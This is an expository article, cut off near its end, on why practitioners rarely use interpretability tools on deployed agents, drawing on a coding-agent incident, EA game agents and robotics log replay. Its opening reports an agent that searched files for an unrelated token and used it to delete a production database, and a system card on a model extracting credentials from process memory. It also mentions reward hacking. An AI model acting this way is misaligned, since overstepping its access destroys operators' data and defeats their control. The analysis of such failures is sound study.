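# Why practitioners outside research labs rarely use interpretability tools on deployed agents

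## Interpretability tools, deployed agents and how their use has been studied

An AI agent is a system that chooses a series of actions towards a goal. Video game characters, robots and language models that call software tools can all be agents. Interpretability tools are meant to show why a model or agent did what it did, and researchers have built many. Practitioners, the people who build, test or run agents as a job, seem to rarely use these tools on deployed agents, meaning agents that are part of a shipped product or work for real users in production or a pilot. Practitioners instead read logs, watch replays, run tests and check outputs by hand. Testing and explaining this impression mostly requires studying people at work, so the evidence comes more from interviews and surveys than from benchmarks.

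### A deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, is the fullest account, and press reports such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* are based on it. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the hosting company Railway a single command to delete the storage volume that held the production data. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything.

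Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms both the command and the token. Railway recovered the data. Without altering the model, it then changed its interface so that deletions wait 48 hours before they become final, and said it would make each token's reach more obvious to the person creating it.

Crane also asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, had not checked, and had broken the rules in its instructions. Crane treats the reply as a confession. It is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model composed it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Features to Actions* that a model's written rationale can persuade the reader and still misstate what drove the decision. An engineer who wanted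 stronger evidence could consider three kinds of tool.

**Explanation methods.** An explanation method is a technique that produces an account of a decision, such as scores for each input feature, a highlighted image, or a counterfactual (a changed input that would have led to a different output). Many of them need only inputs and outputs. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, offers one for agents that call tools. It runs the agent with different subsets of its tools and measures how far the response moves. Write $T$ for the set of $n$ tools and $v(S)$ for the similarity between the response with only the tools in $S$ and the response with all of them. The importance of tool $t_i$ is then its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing credit among players:

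$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(B_\pi \cup \{t_i\}) - v(B_\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders in which the tools could be added, and $B_\pi$ is the set of tools that come before $t_i$ in $\pi$. The score is the average gain in similarity from adding $t_i$.

Horovicz samples about half of the 256 possible subsets of eight tools, so one explanation takes roughly 130 runs. At the same rate, 20 tools would take more than half a million runs, though Horovicz reports that lower rates still give useful estimates. The scores were sensible in tests on simple queries, where removing the top-scoring tool lowered the similarity by an average of 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool.

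To apply this method to PocketOS, an engineer would rebuild the staging task in a sandbox and rerun it many times with the command line or the file search switched off. The engineer would probably find that the command line mattered a lot, which they already knew. The method also handles one prompt and one response at a time and ignores the order of tool calls, although the order (mismatch, search, token, deletion) is most of what needs explaining at PocketOS.

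Some interpretability tools read activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Using these tools requires the model's weights, or help from whoever holds them. Anthropic used them to study failures much like Crane's and published the results in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The analysts collected internal coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission. They give altering a production database in response to a diagnostic question as an example of such behaviour. They cut each transcript just before the destructive step, let the model continue from there, and added chosen vectors to its activations to see what changed. Vectors for calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more likely and deliberation less common, while vectors for frustration, or for a cautious and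 perfectionist character, had the opposite effect.

One session in the card closely resembles the PocketOS case. The model lacked a credential, searched the file system for tokens, and then tried to extract one from the memory of a running process. As it did so, internal features that the analysts had labelled as security risks became active. It would be a mistake to read such a feature as a cause, because the credential search stopped when the analysts amplified the one for unsafe code. According to the card, the tool for turning activations into sentences may also invent details, and the work used early versions of the model. In the card for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic still reports occasional destructive actions, along with internal evidence that the model represents them as transgressions. This kind of analysis comes closest to answering Crane's question, but neither Crane nor Cursor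 could have run it on Opus 4.6, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights.

**Observability tools.** An observability tool collects and displays an agent's traces, errors, cost and timing without looking inside the model. A trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's inputs, outputs, messages and tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is an open standard for recording traces. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that the standard represents each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span, which is one timed step of the trace. Platforms such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Datadog capture much the same material, according to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes how vendors have added evaluation, experiment tracking and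 prompt optimisation.

A trace of the PocketOS session would have shown the mismatch, the search, the file with the token and the delete command, in order and with times. That would be enough to lead an engineer to the two weaknesses Railway responded to, a token with more access than its job required and a delete command that took effect at once. The trace would also contain whatever the model wrote between steps, but it would not establish why the model deleted a volume when it could have asked. Traces have more routine limitations too. Horovicz points out that logs list the tools an agent called but not how much each one contributed. In the system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes, every agent keeps its own log, so an engineer must join several logs to follow one request.

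### Access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigations of AI failures by what the investigator can access. White-box access covers the weights and training data. Grey-box access covers logs, prompts and traces, but not the weights. Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. They consider the grey-box position the most common in practice, and their typical example is a company that deploys someone else's model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean partial access to a model's inner workings, including activations. A company with only logs does not have that access.

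PocketOS did not have the model's weights, which fully explains why nobody there read its activations. But anyone who can call a model can run explanation methods that need only its inputs and outputs. If practitioners ignore those methods too, the reason is cost, skill, or what the methods deliver.

### Who wants an explanation

What counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes developers, who want to know why their agent is failing, from end users, who want to know whether to trust it, and regulators, who want accountability. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a domain expert, a clinician who must justify a diagnosis and needs reasons that refer to features of the case. The survey *Towards Human-centered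 Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) adds business owners and the people a decision affects, who may want to contest it. Some lists omit developers, such as the five groups in the IEEE standard P7001, which *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) gives as end users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses.

The people relevant to the use of tools on deployed agents are the developer, who builds and repairs the agent, and the operator, who runs it and deals with the consequences when it fails. In April 2026, Crane was an operator and the developers were at Cursor. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes the operator's needs after deployment, when engineers without machine-learning training and their managers want to keep the system reliable, troubleshoot surprises and justify its outputs to customers.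 Research on the traces of language-model agents has served operators. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) found that earlier work had used traces for debugging, evaluation and failure diagnosis, and identified no framework that explained an agent's decisions to end users.

### The premise as a question

Do practitioners outside research labs in fact rarely use interpretability tools on deployed agents? When they don't use them, is it because the tools didn't work, because they can't access them, or because they can find the answer sooner in a log?

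Many researchers already suspect that uptake is low. Orgad and colleagues report mounting concern that interpretability work has had little practical effect, and they attribute this partly to the expertise it demands and its reliance on open weights. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable, and an earlier citation analysis found that most citations of interpretability papers do not credit a change to training, architecture or evaluation. These findings reflect how researchers judge and use each other's work, not whether practitioners use the tools. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) asked organisations directly and found explanation methods in use, mostly by the organisations' own engineers.

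### How researchers study practitioners

Most of the evidence comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher asks prepared questions and follows up on the answers. Bhatt and colleagues held interviews about deployed explanations that lasted between thirty minutes and two hours. They asked whether the organisation used explanations, what type, for whom, and how it decided when to use them. Researchers commonly analyse such transcripts using thematic analysis, in which they label passages with short codes and then group the codes into themes.

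In contextual inquiry, the researcher watches someone debug a real system at their workplace and asks about each step, which brings out habits that people forget to mention in an interview. Surveys reach more people but don't allow follow-up questions. In a formative study, the designers of a new tool interview a handful of prospective users to learn what it should do. These studies can describe current practice well, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone needs the tool, because the team had usually decided to build one before the interviews.

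Samples in these studies are small, often one or two dozen people, which is enough to discover what kinds of obstacle exist but not to measure how common each one is. If one practitioner in ten has run into a certain problem, a random sample of twenty will include at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. But if five of the twenty mention a problem, the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from about 9% to 49%. Percentages in such studies can therefore look more precise than they are. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024) reports needs by role, with shares such as 9%, 14% and 25%, the percentages that one person would make up in groups of eleven, seven and four.

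Those calculations also assume random samples, which practitioner studies almost never have. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about thirty people at around twenty organisations about deployed explanations. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the technology, so they had already shown an interest in the subject. A third of the interviewees were executives, and some were professors describing their consulting work. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation and monitoring software, led a separate set of about twenty interviews with data scientists who were not using explanation tools. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether explainability would help with the problems the data scientists had just described. The answers are somewhat useful for identifying problems but give very little indication of whether people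 would use the tools.

### Rejected, untried and unasked

"They don't use it" can mean that practitioners tried a tool and dropped it, that they never tried it, or that no one asked them. When a team drops a tool, that is evidence about the tool, for instance that it was slow or that its output didn't lead to anything useful. When a team never tried one, that is evidence about awareness, access, cost or priorities, and the tool might have worked well for them. If the interviewer never raised the subject, the fact that a team didn't mention a tool isn't evidence that they dropped it or never tried it.

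Studies can easily blur the different reasons for not using a tool. The teams selected for the Fiddler Labs interviews did not "currently" use explanation tools, a description that fits both teams that had given up on them and teams that had never heard of them. In the PocketOS accounts, neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions an interpretability tool, but this doesn't show that either had considered one and found it useless.

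### From classifiers to agents

Much of the industry evidence is also limited because it concerns classifiers and other models that make one prediction at a time. Bhatt and colleagues list deployments such as loan repayment, insurance risk, malicious reviews and smile detection. In each, an explanation has to account for only one output, whereas an agent's failure can build up over dozens of steps that each look reasonable.

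Chaduvula and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They perturbed the input to classifiers that sorted job advertisements and found that feature scores stayed fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for a simple model and 0.61 for a small neural network. They then took 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent and had a language model check each trace against six criteria, without telling it which runs had succeeded. The clearest difference was that the agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures. The pattern did not recur on a second benchmark, where only two runs succeeded.

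Checking traces pointed to what had gone wrong in a particular run, while feature scores could only rank the criteria by their overall link with success. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the scores explained a small regression model fitted to the checker's verdicts, not the agent itself. We don't yet know how well feature scores would work on an agent's individual decisions, or how far an engineer's experience with a loan model predicts what the same engineer would think of the scores when working with an agent.

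## Why game studios watch their agents play

Game studios have built agents for decades, so they developed their ways of finding faults before anyone offered them methods for explaining neural networks. For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who create game agents. Seven worked at large studios, four at independent ones and six in industrial research labs. The interviewers, from Microsoft Research, recruited them by snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. They recorded more than 21 hours of audio and used thematic analysis on the transcripts.

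The eleven studio employees mostly wrote their agents' logic by hand. The lab researchers used machine learning, mainly reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and imitation learning, which trains it to copy recorded play. These researchers worked with commercial games, but their employers expected proofs of concept rather than shipped products. The interview evidence about learned agents therefore comes from people who did not have to keep one working for players.

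The interviewers asked which tools people used and wanted, but the published paper covers only the challenges participants described in designing, implementing and evaluating agents. Jacob and colleagues treat debugging an agent's behaviour as a separate stage and do not report on it, so the absence of explanation tools from the paper is little evidence of how much people use them.

### Agents that designers can read

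The simplest kind of hand-written agent is a finite state machine, which has a set of states, actions for each state, and rules for moving between them. A guard might patrol until it sees the player, chase until it loses sight of them, search for ten seconds and then go back to patrolling. If the guard never gives up the chase, a developer can look up the rule that should have ended it. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), who work at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), point out in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that state machines need little computing power but become very hard to maintain as they grow. EA's goalkeepers ran on a large state machine.

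A behaviour tree arranges an agent's decisions as branches, with actions, such as shooting, at the tips. A sequence node runs its children in order, a selector node chooses which child to run, and a decorator node modifies a single child. A soldier's tree might have a selector with three branches in order of priority: if badly hurt, run to cover and heal; if an enemy is in sight, shoot; otherwise, patrol. To make the soldier more reckless, a designer can move the shooting branch above the healing branch.

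A utility system has no fixed order of priority. It calculates a score $U_a(s)$ for every action $a$ from the current state of the game $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a U_a(s)$$

Suppose shooting scores 0.6 whenever an enemy is in sight, reloading scores 0.65 when the gun is empty, and retreating scores $1 - h$, where $h$ is the share of health remaining. With a loaded gun, the soldier retreats from an enemy once its health falls below 40%. A designer who wants it to be braver raises the score for shooting to 0.7. The soldier now holds out until 30%, as intended, but it also keeps trying to fire an empty gun at an enemy instead of reloading.

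An engineer at a large studio told Jacob and colleagues that changing how the system handles one set of inputs, without a corresponding change for the others, soon leads to dangerous behaviour by accident. Another engineer struggled to keep priorities consistent as a game grew from tens of creatures to hundreds. So hand-written logic can also be hard to understand, even though engineers can read every number in it.

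When the logic is simple enough, developers can often go straight from what they see on screen to a repair. At one studio, a large boss monster became playable on a map designed for small creatures. Players hid where it could not reach them, and it stood there looking stupid. The developers saw the problem by watching and fixed it by adding a script on top of the monster's behaviour tree. The script made the monster move away from the hiding place to lure the player out, then return to normal.

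### Control and the cost of an experiment

Seven participants stressed the importance of designers' control over their agents. One designer of enemies for a shooter felt they had too little control, even though the enemies ran on behaviour trees. The studio's policy kept most of the logic in blocks of code that were opaque to designers. The designer could reorder the blocks but had to ask an engineer to write new ones or expose the settings of existing ones. Explanation methods would not solve this problem, because feature scores for a neural network would not let a designer edit its behaviour.

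Reinforcement learning reduces control further. A lab designer described setting a goal for the agent, running a training session, watching the result, adjusting some parameters and starting again. Each round took days. The agent needed millions of samples, but a lab engineer could at first collect only five a second from the game, so an experiment had to run for a couple of weeks before the agent learned anything. The engineers could not speed the games up because they lacked the computing power and the physics degraded at higher speeds. Unfinished builds also had bugs, such as attacks that did not work, so the agent was not necessarily the cause of a bad result.

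The participants wanted faster training and more direct control, which would help whether or not anyone understood the network. They wanted these even though tools for finding the cause of a problem would seem useful under these conditions, where a wrong guess can set the work back a long way.

### Recordings

Both kinds of agent were hard to evaluate. The shooter designer's most important criterion was "Is it fun?", which no performance statistic measures directly. The same designer thought quality-assurance staff might report unusual but desirable behaviour as a bug, so designers had to play the game themselves. Several engineers were often unsure whether a change had made any difference. One had previously relied on simple automatic checks, such as whether a creature had jumped since the game started, but could not use them in a more open-ended game.

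Three of the people who used reinforcement learning struggled to predict an agent's behaviour from graphs of its training statistics. One said the graphs were useful when the reward exactly matched the outcome the designer wanted. Otherwise, a suspiciously high score could be a sign of reward hacking, in which the agent finds an exploit that earns reward without completing the task. Another preferred to ask whether the agent was fun to play against and looked as if it was doing the right thing. They ran the game, recorded the agent's attempts and watched the recordings.

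Jacob and colleagues discuss these remarks under the heading of interpretability. They suggest saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected a decision, as one possible remedy, and they list interpretability tools among ten research opportunities. They do not describe any participant trying such a tool. The participants mainly wanted to know whether the behaviour was good, which a saliency map does not show. Recordings do show this, but someone has to watch them. One lab engineer called the human effort of evaluating each version of an agent tedious.

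The explanations that studios build into their agents are meant for players. A player has to notice that an enemy has spotted them in time to react, so designers often make characters call out what they are doing, a technique known as barking. One engineer considered an agent a failure if someone watching a video of it started to ask why it was doing something. Barks can also make an agent that follows a simple rule appear to reason in complex ways. They don't have to be accurate as long as the player finds the character believable, but a developer fixing a bug needs an accurate explanation.

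### Decisions in microseconds

An engineer on a sports game had three milliseconds to generate actions for 24 opponents on seven-year-old hardware, or 125 microseconds (µs) per opponent. Another engineer chose a utility system over neural networks partly because of such limits. The figures at EA are similar. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) puts the limit for a test bot at under 100 µs per decision. The goalkeeper that Sestini and colleagues describe in 2026 had 200 µs and used 170 µs on the weakest hardware they tried. The time limit covers reading the game state and returning an action as well as running the network.

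These limits rule out explanation methods that have to run alongside the agent during play, but not analysis of a recorded situation afterwards. The goalkeeper's network has only about 300,000 parameters and, according to an earlier description, takes 110 features as input, such as the relative position of the ball and the velocities of nearby opponents. A feature-scoring method that needed 10,000 runs of the network would take under two seconds, even at 170 µs a run. EA also has the weights, unlike PocketOS. The goalkeeper is therefore close to an ideal case for explanation methods in terms of access and computing time, yet the EA papers describe no use of them to find its faults.

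In the 2023 and 2026 papers, the researchers wanted to get reinforcement learning into production and to describe what stood in the way. They did not set out to study explanation tools, but the papers describe in detail how a studio can build, correct and ship a learned agent without such tools.

### Learned bots for testing

EA first needed learned agents to test its games. Gillberg and colleagues estimate that testing all 601 relevant features of *Battlefield V* by hand would take about half a million hours, or 300 work-years. EA already had scripted bots called AutoPlayers, which carry out objectives such as moving to a place or defending it. But the bots had trouble flying helicopters in *Battlefield 2042*. During early development, even expert players found the helicopters very hard to steer, and their flight settings kept changing. *Dead Space* (2023) had a similar problem in its zero-gravity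 sections, where the player can move and turn in every direction.

The team replaced only the steering code with a neural network. A bot walked to the helicopter under the old script, and the network took over once the bot sat in the pilot's seat. During training, the agent earned reward for staying near the line between waypoints, facing the next waypoint, approaching it and reaching it. It lost reward for flying sideways or upside down. The team could run 250 helicopter agents at once, but only seven in *Dead Space*, a single-player game.

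Developers can read and edit a reward with a few named terms, but it describes what the training encourages, not what the agent will do. In *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2022) argue that agents exploit a reward regardless of the designer's intentions, and that shaping it well takes considerable expertise. Their alternative lets designers train a test bot by playing the game themselves. If the bot does something wrong, the designer takes back the controller, demonstrates the right behaviour and watches the bot try again, without having to work out why the network went wrong.

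Gillberg and colleagues saw more need for explanations. They talked to testers and other experts about what the company would need next, and their list of future work includes explainability: "understanding a behavior, in order to correct it, is essential". Their example is an agent that gets stuck in a critical part of the game because of a bug. This is the clearest sign in the EA papers that someone working on production games wanted an explanation tool. But the list also includes more stable algorithms, easier reward design and better adaptation to a changing game, and the team did not test whether any existing tool would meet the need for explanations.

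If a helicopter bot keeps getting stuck at one building, the cause might be a poor policy (the rule by which the agent picks its next action) or a hole in the building's collision model. If the cause is a hole, retraining the bot to avoid the building would hide the fault that EA built the bot to find.

### A goalkeeper and some soldiers

In the 2026 paper, Sestini and colleagues turn to agents that players meet and set out seven requirements for using reinforcement learning in a large commercial game: short training time, control for designers, a modular design, maintainability, ways to detect and fix bugs, believable behaviour, and low cost at runtime. Interpretability is not a separate requirement. The closest is the one on bugs. Designers need a systematic way to confirm that an agent behaves correctly and an easy way to change it if it does not.

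The researchers' main case is the goalkeeper in *EA SPORTS FC 25*. It ran on a state machine with separate states for positioning and saving, and the positioning state was itself a state machine. Players could see the keeper switch abruptly between states, and developers found the system hard to extend. The researchers replaced only the positioning part with a neural network.

Training initially took two to four days. Five copies of the game on one machine produced about 120 samples a second, whereas simplified research environments can produce thousands. The team cut the time to about 12 hours by updating the network more often on the same data, resetting it periodically, and starting from recordings of the old goalkeeper. They also saved time by training on selected situations, because a full match contains few moments that matter to a goalkeeper. A developer could then start training at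 the end of the day and have a new goalkeeper the next morning.

Players may also find an exploit after release, such as a type of attack that reliably beats the goalkeeper. The researchers allowed about four hours to correct one and did it in two to four by fine-tuning (further training aimed at the weakness). *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) gives longer times for largely the same method, with 18 to 24 hours for the main training and three to six for each correction.

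The second case concerns soldiers in *Battlefield 6*, whose hand-written movement followed rigid paths. The researchers trained a network to walk to a waypoint around obstacles. Training took about two hours, with up to 240 agents learning at once. The network was small, so reading the surroundings took longer than running it. Casting 24 rays to detect obstacles took 27 µs, while using a small map of the area around the soldier took 14 µs and gave similar results. The soldier with learned movement won 11 of 20 duels against a hand-written opponent. The researchers consider this similar performance, though with 20 duels the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

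The learned movement replaces one action in the soldier's behaviour tree, and the code for aiming and shooting stays the same. If a soldier walks into a wall, the developers know roughly where to look. They have no similar way to inspect the movement network, but it does so little that they may not need one. Sestini and colleagues prefer this arrangement to a single network that does everything, partly because studios value the modularity and interpretability of the older systems. Companies that build business software on language models often prefer fixed workflows too.

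### What players received

The goalkeeper shipped one edition later than the game in which the researchers tested it. In July 2025, Sabatino, Navarro and Caleffi announced in *Pitch Notes* that *EA SPORTS FC 26* would have learned goalkeeper positioning on PC and newer consoles. They said it works only in certain situations and never controls a save or a catch. EA (2026) described it in March as part of the released game. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the goalkeeper study, refers to "training and shipping" the agent. The *Battlefield 6* soldiers fought their duels in a testing environment, and the researchers do not claim that players ever encountered them.

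The goalkeeper is a deployed agent in a game series whose edition two releases earlier peaked at 21 million weekly players. It is also a small agent, with a network that outputs a direction and intensity of movement and hand-written code that controls when to use them.

### How EA finds a goalkeeper's faults

EA evaluates a newly trained goalkeeper in three ways. An automatic test fires 2,000 shots at it and counts the saves. The studio's testers and professional players then play against it and report what looks wrong. Finally, the goalkeeper goes through 344 small tests written by experts, each of which puts the players and the ball in a particular position and checks for a particular response. For example, one checks whether the goalkeeper moves towards the right-hand post when a striker threatens it. Whenever someone finds a new problem by hand, the team adds a test for it so that the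 fault can't return unnoticed after retraining.

In the automatic test, the learned goalkeeper saved 73.5% of the shots and the old one saved 65.6%. On the expert tests, the learned goalkeeper did slightly worse, passing 91.5% and failing about 29, while the old one passed 94.0% and failed about 21. Sestini and colleagues explain that most of these tests were written with the old goalkeeper in mind. A failed test can therefore mean either that the goalkeeper made a mistake or that it found another acceptable way to play, and someone has to watch it play to tell which.

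Watching also helped the team find causes. Early on, it was fairly easy to train a goalkeeper that beat the old one, but it moved about restlessly, as no human goalkeeper would. With the help of a professional goalkeeper, the researchers traced this to stamina. A real goalkeeper has to conserve energy, while the simulated one never got tired and could save more shots by moving all the time. They added a penalty for noisy movement and a reward for staying near the line between the ball and the centre of the goal. The team worked out why the agent behaved as it did from their knowledge of football and of the reward, without having to examine the network.

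Players also find faults after release. EA found from player feedback and its own data that goalkeepers in its football game sometimes reacted poorly to first-time shots, according to its notes for a holiday update. When a goalkeeper is part learned and part hand-written, a developer has to find out which part causes such a fault before retraining can help.

### Does retraining replace diagnosis?

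In the goalkeeper study, developers correct the agent without needing to know which part of the network caused a failure. They build a training scenario from one situation in which the goalkeeper fails, then train new networks on it, drawing half of each batch of data from the new scenario and half from everything the previous goalkeeper experienced. Afterward, they add the new data to the old and move on to the next failure. This procedure may seem to show that studios don't need explanations because they can retrain an agent in an afternoon.

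The researchers applied the procedure to three especially difficult failures, one after another. After each correction, they measured success on all three and on the scenarios from the final phase of the main training.

| Success rate | Before | After correcting failure 1 | After correcting failure 2 | After correcting failure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training phase | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
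| Failure 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Failure 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Failure 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

Each correction helped with the failure it addressed, and the average over the four rows rose from 33.0% to 55.2%. But correcting the first failure reduced success on the second from 13.8% to almost zero, and correcting the third lowered it by 11 points. Sestini and colleagues do not consider these losses significant in their case, since the average still improved. They also warn that repeated fine-tuning erodes earlier skills, and they repeat the warning in the 2026 paper, using the standard term "catastrophic forgetting". A live game that receives corrections for months would go through many more than three rounds.

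The developers found these side effects by running every test again. A large test suite can catch such damage without revealing its cause, which may be enough when a new attempt takes a few hours. It is less helpful when two corrections keep undoing each other. Developers would then benefit from knowing what the two situations have in common inside the network, and an explanation method might conceivably show it. Nobody has good evidence either way. As late as August 2026, Rachum and colleagues still had only a plan for a head-to-head test of whether explanation methods help to repair agents trained by reinforcement learning.

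After the third failure was corrected, the goalkeeper still succeeded only 14% of the time, but the researchers judged that the situation was inherently hard and the rate was close to the best anyone could expect. Without that judgement, a developer might have spent days on further training.

Retraining therefore replaces only the search for a cause inside the network. People still have to notice the failure, work out which situations it occurs in, check that the learned part caused it, and decide what a good goalkeeper would have done. The stamina problem needed a change to the reward, because more training on the old reward would only have reinforced it.

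Frequent retraining also limits how long an explanation stays useful. Each correction starts from new networks, and games in development can change daily, so an account of how last week's network made its decisions may not apply to this week's. A test that checks whether the goalkeeper covers the right-hand post stays useful however many times EA replaces the network, which gives a studio with limited time a good reason to write the test first.

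Sestini and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that learned agents often behave as black boxes, which makes them hard to interpret and assess. They propose better evaluation, through performance measures and analysis of behaviour, so that developers and designers can trust the agents, but they do not ask for tools to inspect the network's internals.

### Where debugging time goes

The EA papers report how long a correction takes to train but not how long a person takes to find what needs correcting. Pinto Gomez and Petrillo (2025), in *Identifying Video Game Debugging Bottlenecks*, measured something close to this at one studio. They surveyed 20 developers, interviewed ten of them and recorded the screens of four during 32 debugging sessions totaling 188.7 minutes. The developers spent 108 minutes locating the system at fault, 70 minutes trying to understand the bug and six minutes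 fixing it.

The six minutes understate the work of fixing bugs because they exclude repairs by colleagues. A session ended once the developer had identified a fix or found that a colleague in another role would have to make it. The recordings covered crashes, misbehaving objects and interface problems, not faults in agents. Only 21 of the 921 bugs in the studio's database were categorized as artificial intelligence, and the researchers left those for later work. The balance could be different for learned agents, since a fix might take hours of training, though a developer can leave that running overnight.

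Still, if people who debug learned agents also spend most of their own time finding the fault, faster retraining will not save them much time. A tool that pointed to the faulty part would, and interpretability researchers hope to build one. The developers in the study used more familiar methods. Of the roughly 50 minutes they spent inspecting the components of a game, they spent 20 playing back video of the bug and half a minute reading logs.

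They also complained about how much data they had to go through, and often asked for a tool that would digest it for them. Pinto Gomez and Petrillo plan to work on reproducing bugs. They want testers to record the game's state while playing, so that a developer can replay the moment something went wrong and inspect it layer by layer. Such a tool would make watching much more useful, and for a learned agent it would also save the exact inputs that an explanation method needs.

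## How robotics companies debug robots with logs and field tests

Robotics engineers already have much of the replay tool that Pinto Gomez and Petrillo want for games. They record the messages that pass between the parts of a robot and play them back after a failure. This practice came up in interviews for *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues, 2020). The Carnegie Mellon University researchers interviewed 12 people at 11 robotics companies and institutions, but excluded two whose work did not involve robotics software. Of the other ten, seven worked for companies, from startups to multinationals, and three in academia or a research lab.

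The researchers found 12 testing practices and nine challenges but make no claim about how common each practice is. The sample questions in their paper cover which tests people run, what makes tests hard to write and run, and whether people use simulation. None of them covers explanations of a robot's decisions, so the absence of explanation tools from the 12 practices does not show that the engineers had rejected them.

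In a field test, engineers run the whole robot somewhere similar to the place where it will work. One engineer did this once or twice a week, and two others spent a week or two on it after each development cycle. Field tests can be dangerous. One robot arm moved unexpectedly and hit a tester's knee. They are also hard to automate, partly because the right behaviour is hard to define. If a robot stops five centimetres from its destination, someone has to decide whether that counts as a failure. A manager at a cleaning-robot startup thought it was cheaper to pay an intern to test by hand than to build a camera system that could check the robot automatically. Four of the ten said their intuition was an important tool for testing and debugging.

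### Record-and-replay

Five participants kept detailed logs while their robots ran. Many roboticists can do this easily because they use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework for connecting the programs that control a robot. *Robotics Software Engineering* (García, Strüber and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 156 roboticists and found that 88.5% used it. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) explains ROS with the example of a restaurant robot, whose software consists of separate programs called nodes. One node publishes laser readings to a named channel, called a topic. Another subscribes to that topic, estimates where the robot is, and publishes the estimate for the navigation software.

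Suppose a delivery robot stops for no obvious reason in an empty corridor. An engineer could investigate with record-and-replay as follows:

1. While the robot works, a recorder such as the ROS tool rosbag subscribes to the topics and saves each message with its time.
2. Back at a desk, the engineer leaves the real sensors off and has rosbag publish the saved laser readings in their original order and at their original pace.
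3. The other nodes process the readings as if the robot were still in the corridor, and the engineer checks what each one publishes. Perhaps the laser picked up a reflection from a glass door, the obstacle detector reported a wall, and the planner stopped the robot.
4. The engineer changes the detector to ignore such reflections and plays the recording again. If the wall disappears and the planner now tells the robot to continue, the detector's mistake explains the stop.

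A principal engineer at an academic institution told Afzal and colleagues that they often did not know why robots made their choices. By playing back the data, the engineer said, "we can see why the robot made the choice it did". The engineer would then adjust the algorithm to see how the behaviour changed. This method uses ordinary logs to explain what a robot did. The last step resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that the engineer changes the program rather than the input.

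Only one engineer described replay in these terms, although two others used it for debugging. Replay works well when the messages between nodes have a clear meaning, such as "wall ahead". If a single neural network turned camera images directly into motor commands, the engineer could replay the images and reproduce the bad command but would have no intermediate messages to inspect. An explanation method might help in that case.

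Replay has another limitation, which applies to any kind of program. Let $o_1, \dots, o_T$ be the recorded sensor readings. The original program $\pi$ output the actions $a_t = \pi(o_1, \dots, o_t)$, and the corrected program $\pi'$ outputs $a'_t = \pi'(o_1, \dots, o_t)$. If $k$ is the first time at which $a'_k \neq a_k$, the replay is a fair test of the correction up to and including time $k$. After that, the corrected robot would have moved differently and received different readings, but the recording still contains the old ones. In the corridor example, the new program outputs commands to drive on, but the laser readings were recorded while the robot stood still.

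For this reason, Afzal and colleagues consider replay unsuitable for tests that need feedback between the robot and its surroundings. They also warn that developers can fit a program too closely to the recordings they have. One participant added that a replay must reproduce the timing and order of messages. Otherwise, a fault that depends on one message arriving just before another may not appear.

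### Simulation in the interviews and the survey

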